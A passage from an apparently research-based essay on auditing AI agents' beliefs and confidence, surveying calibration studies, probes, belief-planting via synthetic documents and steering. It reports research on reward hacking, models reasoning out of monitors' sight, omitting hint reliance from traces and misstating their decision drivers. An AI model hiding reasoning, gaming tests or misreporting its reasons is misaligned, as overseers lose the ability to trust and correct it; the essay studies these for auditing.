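A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) compared the two in early OpenAI models. On unfamiliar questions, the token probabilities fell very low, while the stated confidence stayed too high.

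Counting repeated answers needs no access to the model's internals, but Keeling and Street's objection still applies, since nothing is known to make the share of answers match a credence. Counting is also imprecise when confidence is high. If the agent would answer "complete" 98 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 sampled answers are all "complete" is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.5 per cent, the chance is about 61 per cent. A hundred matching answers therefore can't reliably distinguish a credence of 0.98 from one of 0.995, although that difference matters when the bookings are at risk.

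The method used to measure confidence can reverse a finding. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models kept their answers when challenged. A sensible model should keep an answer more often when it is more confident in it. The paper scored this relationship from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the model's tendency to keep an answer always rises with its confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement across samples, but −0.89 when it was measured by token probabilities.

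### Probes

A probe can pick up information that a model's answers leave out. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then trained probes to tell the altered problems from the originals and scored the probes by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered problem gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored above 0.98 on all five models.

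But the same probes performed near chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. The models' stated confidence was no more useful, because it fell at one of two extreme values and the models were wrong about equally often at both.

A probe might therefore detect a discrepancy in the backup log without showing how confident the agent is that the backup is complete. Training a probe to measure confidence directly is difficult because nobody has a list of the model's actual degrees of confidence to train it on. Researchers usually train on whether each proposition is true instead, so the probe may again pick up information that the model doesn't use.

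### Working backwards from choices

An auditor can also estimate an agent's credence from the threshold for acting, loss ÷ (loss + gain), by raising the possible loss until the agent changes its choice. If the agent chooses to delete the old copy until the loss reaches 49 times the gain, its credence should be about 49/50, or 0.98. An advantage of this method is that it measures something that affects action.

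Inferring an agent's confidence from its choices works only if the agent weighs gains and losses as the auditor supposes. Wilder points out in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour can look rational if one attributes strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. Telling a model what to value may not solve the problem. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of the user's.

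Sun and colleagues divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts, one from having the wrong probability and one from not choosing the best action given that probability. Suppose deleting gains 1 unit if the backup is complete and loses 20 if it is faulty, and the true probability that it is complete is 0.90. The agent states 0.98, which favours deletion, but tests the backup anyway. Deleting would have lost 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 units on average. The error in the stated probability therefore counts as a loss of 1.1, and testing instead of deleting counts as an equal gain. Sun and colleagues say a result like this may mean that the model bases its decision on a different belief from the one it reports.

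A model may also choose badly because it can't work out which choice is best. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities, it reliably chose the best action with a medium amount of reasoning, but did so only 87 to 90 per cent of the time without reasoning. They also found that training a model to make better decisions didn't improve the probabilities it stated, so good decisions are not evidence that a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

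If the reasoning disposition account is right, an agent's choices can also be a misleading measure of its confidence. An agent that takes for granted that the backup is complete will accept a small bet on it at almost any odds, so an auditor would infer a credence of 1 from its choices. If a serious danger then overrides the default, the auditor would infer 0.98, even though the agent's confidence hasn't changed. Sam's bets on the Ferris wheel likewise changed while her credence stayed the same. To study that switch, an auditor needs a measure of confidence that doesn't come from the agent's choices.

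### How well calibrated recent models are

The most recent detailed figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. These are the results for two of them, both of which now have successors:

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
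| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89 | 20 | 86.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0–59 | 1 | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

With these four bins, the ECE is about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in its top range but overconfident in the eighties, where only 13 of its 20 answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90 per cent confidence in every answer, including its 21 wrong ones, so its confidence is little help in finding them. When the evidence was buried, Fable 5 also became overconfident in its top range, where its stated confidence averaged 93.5 per cent but only 88.9 per cent of its answers were correct.

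Slightly older models had Brier scores from 0.103 to 0.367 in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but its score at high effort was slightly worse, at 0.121.

Calibration also varied with the kind of question. Some questions had answers that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models tended to give their answers to these a probability of 25 per cent, the chance of guessing right among four options, but were right more often. The same models could be overconfident on other questions, so a good calibration score on quiz questions is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated about backups.

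### Whether the stated probability guides the action

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of whether the probability a model states guides what it does. They asked a model for the probability of an outcome and, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose an action based on the same evidence. They then compared its answers with the true outcome.

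In the first test, the action must carry no extra information about the outcome once the stated probability is known. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 backups a probability of 0.9, and 90 are complete, so its calibration is perfect. It deletes the old copy at once in 50 cases and runs a trial restore first in the other 50. If 49 backups in the first group are complete but only 41 in the second, the agent's choices distinguish good backups from bad ones better than its figures do. It must be responding to evidence that the figure of 0.9 leaves out. With p for the stated probability, a for the action and θ for the outcome, the test requires that

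P(θ given p and a) = P(θ given p).

The second test requires choices to shift in order as the stated probability rises. An agent that can only delete or test should delete more often when it gives a higher probability that the backup is complete. With three or more actions, the right order is less obvious, so Yamin and colleagues look for a set of values, one for each action, that could represent how much more attractive the action is when the outcome is positive. They sort the stated probabilities into five groups and check whether any set of values makes the average value of the chosen actions rise from group to group. This avoids assuming anything about the model's preferences.

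A program that states random probabilities and picks random actions would pass the first test, so both tests are necessary. A model that passes both behaves like some roughly rational agent that really has the stated credences. Yamin and colleagues say passing is closer to failing to disprove the model's report than to proving it. A model that misreported its credences skilfully enough could also pass.

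The tests covered GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each worked through 200 cases in each of four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 16 per cent for heart disease but only 2 per cent for fever. The average reduction was 15 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for GPT-5 at high effort. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the problem.

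The second test went better. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed it, and six were consistent with a weaker version in which the average may stay level but never falls. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the order. So in most cases the models' choices broadly followed their stated probabilities, but other information about the patient also affected the choices.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models that the probabilities they gave would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the probabilities about as much as repeating the question did.

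### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the credence as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They ask whether one such number per case can account for everything a model states and chooses about that case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

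- judging from a health profile whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
- judging from a transcript whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles;
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

For every case, each model answered 16 separate prompts. Three were questions about how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, a point on a five-point scale, or one of five probability ranges. The other 13 called for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. Four gave a probability above which the model should act, four included a bet, and four specified how bad one kind of error was relative to the other.

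The last 12 prompts came in matched sets. A bet that wins r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above 1/(r + 1). The same threshold applies when missing a real case is r times as bad as a false alarm. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

In their statistical model, the hidden number z lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities that the language model states are scattered around it. For each decision prompt, the chance that the model acts depends on z like this:

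log(P(act) ÷ (1 − P(act))) = α + β × log(z ÷ (1 − z)), with β above 0.

The values of α and β can differ between prompts but must be the same for every case. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes the model more likely to act. The model's implied decision threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases and tested predictions on another. They inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. Capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones much lower. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the predictions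 stayed accurate even for a type of decision prompt and a domain that the researchers had left out when fitting α and β.

For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if guessing gives a concordance of 0.50, all the other answers give 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 92 per cent. This is the best evidence that asking a capable model is a reasonable way to measure whatever drives its decisions. Stated probabilities from weaker models were much less informative.

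The implied thresholds also depended on the model's capability. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the thresholds in its instructions, whether the prompt described a bet or the penalties for errors. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently. An auditor who calculated credences directly from these models' bets would therefore get values that are too low.

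Smolin and Wilder also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases per domain five separate times, without giving a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the model for a probability five times. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning came before them.

If the backup agent has already reasoned about the backup, its confidence in a new conversation with the same log may differ from its confidence in the original one. But asking in the original conversation might change what the agent does next. It is better to copy the conversation just before the deletion and ask in the copy, several times and in several wordings.

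It is less clear how much all this shows about belief. Suppose a program used only a patient's age, and for older patients it stated higher probabilities and recommended screening more often. A single hidden number would predict its answers well too. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their behaviour, and they accept that a sceptic could agree and still deny that the models believe anything.

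### Contradictory forecasts and contrary bets

Concordance measures only whether a model ranks cases in the right order, so it could score well while its probabilities contradict one another. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities break the laws of probability exactly when they allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against anyone who trades at those probabilities.

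Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models the recent daily returns of various stocks and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bets a third of a unit on each of the first two events and a third of a unit against the combined one gains (0.8167 − 0.7833) ÷ 3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

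The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, a hundredfold difference, while the Brier scores of the 15 models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The profit also measures how far a set of probabilities is from being coherent. At a profit of 0.002, the model's probabilities could be made coherent by moving each by at most 0.2 percentage points. At 0.199, at least one would have to move by about 20 percentage points.

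Irrelevant remarks, even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Randomness doesn't explain the contradictions, since 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

These findings are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. An inconsistency of a percentage point or two hardly affects which patients a model ranks as most at risk. It matters more for a nearly certain proposition, because the credences of 0.98 and 0.995 in the backup example are only 1.5 points apart. An auditor can reduce the inconsistency by asking about related possibilities together, such as a complete backup, a damaged file and a missing table.

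Pal and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a stated probability guides action. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then asked them to bet at odds set by the site's forecasters. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet on it if the odds imply 0.45. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain this, because the stronger models bet correctly on a fair coin. An earlier study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), also found no significant link between the betting odds models proposed and their stated confidence, except for GPT-4o.

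Pal and colleagues found that better calibration did not reliably go with more consistent betting. The correlations between the two were −0.46 and −0.25 for token probabilities, and 0.25 and 0.11 for stated probabilities. Seven models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, so they don't show that calibration makes betting less consistent. They also give an auditor no reason to treat a good calibration score as evidence of consistent bets.

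The experiment's design allows a milder explanation. The betting prompt gave the model the market's probability and told it to form its own estimate before betting, so the model may have used a new estimate instead of the one it gave earlier. The example prompt that Pal and colleagues print also shows a worked bet on "yes" but none on "no", which could have influenced the choice. Newer models may also do better, since Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models make decisions that are more consistent with their stated probabilities.

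### Propositions that nobody asks about

In all of these experiments, the prompt presents the proposition as uncertain. It names the disease or the suspected werewolf, and the system has to give a probability or make a decision that depends on whether the proposition is true. Here, Renzo's decision table would already include the column in which the proposition is false.

On the reasoning disposition account, a belief shows in the possibilities a person leaves out when making a decision. If somebody asked Renzo how likely the ticket scanner was to work, he might answer 0.9999 whether or not he had considered the scanner when he chose his train. The question might also make him start considering it.

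Yamin and colleagues' tests also don't distinguish an agent that always weighs the 2 per cent chance of a faulty backup from one that ignores it until the harm becomes salient. Both agents can state the same probabilities that a backup is complete, and delete more readily as those probabilities rise. Both pass the first test as long as their choices reveal nothing about which backups are complete beyond what their stated probabilities do. Smolin and Wilder's hidden number could also fit both agents, because it predicts a model's choices without showing which possibilities the model considered.

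The agent's plan for the night also depends on propositions that no prompt mentions, such as that the job copied the right database and that the restore tool works. An auditor can ask the agent how probable each one is, but asking makes the agent think about the proposition. To find out whether the agent was taking it for granted, the auditor has to examine how the agent reasons without being asked.

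## Testing whether the system reasons from the proposition

The most direct way to test whether an agent reasons from a proposition is to change one thing and see what else changes. Researchers have trained propositions into models, altered models' activations and removed evidence from prompts. Some have also compared the effects with the reasons models give for their choices, and the interventions have been more reliable evidence of what the models reason from.

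### Planted beliefs

Researchers who plant a false belief in a model can compare that model with an otherwise identical copy without the belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The simplest was a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the best one. A second method, mechanistic editing, changes selected weights so that, for example, the model links "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F instead of 350°F.

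The third method was synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in a world where the fact is true. The researchers then trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents for one fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

Slocum and colleagues used three measures of how deeply a model believed a fact. The first was whether the model used the fact when reasoning about distantly related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven. It should also give a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

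To test whether the model would stand by the planted fact when challenged, the researchers told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

Finally, they used probes to see whether the model represented the planted fact the way it represents true statements. A standard probe learns from ordinary true and false statements. For a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to tell the false ones from the true ones. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training.

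Mechanistic editing failed throughout. Facts from a system prompt carried over to indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. The synthetic documents did best, though the result depended on the kind of fact:

| Kind of fact | Example | Result with synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Used and defended; the strict probes caught none |
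| Recent event that contradicts the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used and defended; the strict probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Used and mostly defended; the strict probes caught it |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used less, and fragile under scrutiny; the strict probes caught it |

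How probable the original model already found the false answer accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures.

In one side experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single text. Variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions about the fact, but it greatly increased their use of the fact in indirect tasks. So two models can give similar answers about a proposition but differ greatly in how much they reason from it.

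The judge skipped any answer that did not clearly fit either fact, so the scores measure which fact a model used when it visibly used one, not how often it used either. This weakness matters to an auditor because the skipped answers may include plans in which the proposition played no part.

In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the model believed the law or that it didn't, depending on the test. It is more accurate to report that the model reasons from the law when solving problems.

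Later studies give more reason for caution. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. This result may differ from the cake example because these subjects involve attitudes as much as facts.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether a planted belief would shape what a model learned later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in other ways, but telling them in the training prompt that the hacking is acceptable can prevent the wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents containing a similar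 message, and then on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that it could cheat.

Before the second stage, the model seemed to believe the message. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts, held to it in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for models that had never seen the documents. Synthetic documents did steer later learning when they linked reward hacking to specific ethical views. That association was new and didn't have to displace an old one.

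This doesn't prove that the model lacked the belief, because Ross and Schroeder's account concerns what a believer does in reasoning, and a training algorithm adjusts weights without reasoning. But it does mean an auditor can't assume a belief will have the same effects after the next round of training.

Training a model to believe one fact can also change its confidence in others. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training moved the model's probabilities for other statements from near 0 or 1 towards the middle. An auditor who uses planted beliefs therefore has to measure the model's confidence again after planting them.

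A developer could plant in one copy of the agent the assumption that a backup job which ends without an error has copied everything, then check whether the audit's other tests detect it. This general assumption is more useful to plant than a belief about last night's backup. If the tests miss the planted default, their failure to find one in the original agent is weak evidence that it has none.

### Information that a model doesn't use

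Planting requires retraining the model, while probing requires only access to its activations. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like representation to a range of models. They trained probes on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a network reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

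In the large models, the probes separated truth from falsehood well, as accuracy requires. Shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, which is the uniformity condition. The results were particularly good for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts, such as those that define belief by its function.

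Evidence of use matters most here, because a probe can accurately read an activation that has no effect on the system's decision. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and both are +1 when the backup is complete and −1 when it is faulty. The decision to delete the old copy depends only on b. A probe that reads a will be right every time. If a researcher sets a to −1, the probe indicates a faulty backup, but the agent still deletes the old copy. Only changing b prevents the deletion. Real networks have thousands of activations, and many of them vary together, so a probe can easily find the equivalent of a.

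Goel and colleagues' arithmetic probes, which detected planted errors but hardly predicted wrong answers, may be a case of this. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found the reverse, with probe readings that were inaccurate about the world but tracked something the model used. The probes were trained to predict whether an answer was correct, but couldn't do so while the model was producing it. They were much better at predicting whether the model would later retract the answer, and steering the model's internal belief changed whether it did. Their readings could also contradict the model's response to a separate request to verify the same claim.

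For testing whether an agent reasons from a proposition, an inaccurate reading of its representation that controls its behaviour is more useful than an accurate one that doesn't. The auditor can shift the agent's representation of "the backup is complete" towards false and see whether the agent adds a trial restore to its plan. The result is more convincing if a random shift of the same size leaves the plan unchanged, because otherwise the shift may have just disrupted the agent. The agent's answers on unrelated matters should also stay the same, because otherwise the shift may have made it more cautious about everything.

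Steering still can't distinguish an outright belief from a high credence, because an agent that weighs the risk of a fault will also add a trial restore if steering raises its estimate of that risk.

### Stated reasons and inferred ones

It would be much easier to ask the agent what its decision rested on. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how far such answers can be trusted. They gave models pairs of options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The options were drugs, public policies or software, and the drugs were rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option in a pair was better on every attribute. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most.

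Freedman and Toni then inferred the deciding attribute from the choices. They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and took d to be option A's level minus option B's. For each model and theme, they used 400 problems to estimate a weight β for each attribute f:

log(P(A) ÷ (1 − P(A))) = β₀ + Σ βf × df

Suppose the weight is 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety, and β₀ is 0. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and they are equal on the rest. Efficacy contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, which favours A, and safety contributes 1.0 × (−2) = −2.0, which favours B. The total is −0.5, so the probability of choosing A is about 0.38. The formula therefore predicts B, and the inferred driver is safety, although efficacy has the larger weight. If the model picks B and its stated driver is efficacy, the stated and inferred drivers differ.

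Across four small model families, each with and without extended reasoning, the formula correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on 100 new problems per theme. The attribute that the model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 per cent of the time, ranging from 55.9 per cent for software to 69.7 per cent for policies. The match rate was about the same, at 61.3 per cent, when the model was asked in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was.

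Some of these mismatches occur when the two largest contributions are similar in size. Freedman and Toni found that the stated driver was wrong in 42.0 per cent of cases in the quarter where the two contributions were closest, and in 11.0 per cent in the quarter where they were furthest apart. Calling a stated driver "wrong" assumes that the formula has found the real one, which is only an inference.

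To check the inference, researchers removed each driver from the prompt in 314 cases where the inferred and stated drivers disagreed. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2 per cent of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0 per cent of the time. The inferred driver was therefore usually the better guide, although the stated one still mattered in many cases. The models also hardly ever named an attribute that couldn't matter, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

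Extended reasoning improved the match in all three themes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B. The match got worse for Ministral, whose reasoning version was a separately trained model. Larger current models may report their reasons better, but an auditor would need to test the specific model.

The method misses the propositions that an agent takes for granted. Every model in the experiment may have assumed that the ratings were honest. The formula gives that assumption no weight because the ratings never varied in honesty, and no model would have listed it as an attribute. To find out whether a deletion depends on the backup being complete, the auditor has to vary the evidence that it is. The log could contain a warning in some versions of the task, or the new file could be a third of the expected size, while the free space and the deadline vary independently. If the agent deletes just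 as readily in every version, its decision didn't depend on whether the backup was complete.

### What a silent trace shows

Suppose the agent's trace goes from the log to the deletion without mentioning that the backup might be faulty. The agent may have taken for granted that the backup was complete, but it may also have weighed the risk without writing about it, or never connected the deletion with the backup.

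Omitting the risk from a trace is stronger evidence that an agent takes completeness for granted if other kinds of agent rarely omit it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the agent takes completeness for granted and that it weighs the risk. Agents that take completeness for granted omit the risk from their traces 95 per cent of the time. If agents that weigh the risk omit it only 10 per cent of the time, an omission raises the probability that the agent takes completeness for granted to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If they omit it 60 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to about 0.61.

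Recent evidence points towards the second situation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Multiplying a small risk by a large loss is much easier than solving such problems.

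Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when the base model, the network before its later training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers work to lower perplexity because that makes models better in general, so models are likely to keep getting better at reasoning without written steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, therefore argues that laboratories should publish every model's perplexity and how well it reasons without written steps.

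A model might also leave something out of its trace because it can control what it writes there. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little such control. Wang and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how well a trace can be monitored. A model that is able to leave something out also may not do so unprompted.

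Hint experiments show more directly that a trace can omit something that affected the answer. The researcher adds a cue to the prompt, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion, and checks whether the model's answer depends on it. Models sometimes follow the cue without acknowledging it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors of written reasoning with monitors of reasoning that stays in a model's activations. How well the monitors detected reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. One relevant property of the task was whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning that supports it. A result from maths may therefore not apply to file deletion, where many lines of thought lead to the same command.

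It is harder to tell whether a model has usually settled on its answer before stating it in the trace. Slocum and colleagues found that when a model states a conclusion early in its trace, it seldom reverses it later, even when instructed to look for contradictions. The model may have settled on the answer in advance, or it may have reached the conclusion in the first few lines and then kept to it.

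An auditor can test this by cutting off the agent's trace at successive points and asking for a command each time. If the agent already chooses to delete the old copy when the trace stops after the first line, the later paragraphs about the log didn't produce the decision. If the command changes once the trace mentions the file size, that passage probably contributed.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages the model to keep as much information as possible about its output in the trace. The method improved monitors' predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. It would help an auditor predict the deletion, but it would help less with detecting a default, because a trace can accurately state "I will delete the old copy" and still omit the assumption that makes deletion seem safe.

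A trace that does mention a possible fault is more informative, provided the mention affects the plan. If the agent writes "The backup could be incomplete, so I will restore one table first", this shows that it is not simply taking for granted that the backup is complete. But "I should make sure the backup is complete" may be no more than a habit of phrasing if the agent then goes straight on to the deletion.

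### Premises that a user supplies

An agent often gets a proposition from its user. For example, a user might write that last night's backup is complete and ask the agent to go ahead. If the agent then plans on that basis, it may believe that the backup is complete, or it may only be accepting the premise for the sake of the task.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how readily models go along with such claims. The study paired factual questions with different ways of expressing a belief, and tested 16 models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Larger models went along with the user's claim less than smaller ones did, and instruction-tuned models did so less than base models. Some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others.

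The effect of wording doesn't show whether the models believed the claims. A person who says "I'm certain" is more likely to be right than one who says "I suppose", so a model that forms beliefs from testimony ought to respond to the difference, but a model that is only being agreeable might respond to it too.

Slocum and colleagues have better evidence on this point. In one experiment, they told the model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions, but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models behaved similarly even when persuasive system prompts presented the fact as true. They used it in practical tasks, but often gave it up in debate. Models that had learned the same facts from synthetic documents mostly kept them.

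This is how acceptance should differ from belief. Use in practical tasks didn't separate the two groups, and neither did the standard truth probes, which also classified most of the prompted facts as true. An auditor who relies on either test could mistake a working assumption for a belief.

Resistance to challenge is also an imperfect test, because a good believer changes its mind when it gets good evidence. If the model has any reason to trust the speaker, "You were just finetuned on something false" is evidence, and a model that ignores it may be stubborn rather than sincere. A fairer test is to release the agent from the premise without saying whether it is true, for instance by asking it to set the task aside and assess what the company could recover tomorrow. An agent that had only accepted the user's claim is then free to drop it, while one that believed the claim has no new reason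 to.

### An inexpensive precaution

All these tests can show that a proposition affects what the agent does. The agent may be leaving out the possibility that the proposition is false, as the reasoning disposition account requires, or including it with a low probability. To tell which, the auditor needs a choice where the two ways of reasoning lead to different actions.

Offering the agent a precaution can test whether it reasons from the proposition that the new backup is sound. Suppose deleting the old copy loses 20 units if the new backup is faulty, and the agent can instead use 0.1 units to move the old copy to an idle server until morning. An agent that gives a fault a 2 per cent chance expects the precaution to save 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units, four times what it uses, so it moves the copy. An agent that leaves the fault out of its reasoning expects the precaution to save nothing, so it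 deletes the old copy.

The task shouldn't explain what the precaution is for, because that would remind the agent that the backup might be incomplete. It can list the idle server as one of several places where the agent may move files, with the price of each. The auditor also needs to measure, in a separate copy of the conversation, how confident the agent is that the backup is complete. Moving the file is worthwhile only if that confidence is below 1 − 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.995, so an agent that is more confident has good reason to delete the file even if it has weighed the risk.

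Some agents prefer reversible actions whatever they believe, which would make them look as if they were weighing risk carefully. To detect this habit, a tester could offer the same choice for a file that nobody could need again, such as an empty test database. An agent that still chooses to keep the file isn't responding to the chance of a faulty backup.

An auditor can run this test using only prompts, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations and planting requires the ability to retrain it. The test depends on the agent being able to weigh a small risk against a small precaution, so the auditor should first state the 2 per cent risk and check that the agent takes the precaution. If the agent takes the precaution when the task states the risk but deletes without it when the task doesn't, and still gives a probability of 0.98 that the backup is complete when asked, it was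 most likely treating the backup as complete.

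## Testing whether high error costs override the default

An agent that takes a proposition for granted when little is at stake should stop relying on it when a mistake would do serious harm. Most experiments on this use quiz questions that the model can answer or decline to answer. Researchers vary the penalty for a wrong answer to see whether the model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

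### When to answer and when to abstain

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. If a model has confidence c in its answer, its expected score for answering is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × λ = c(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more, which means when

c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ).

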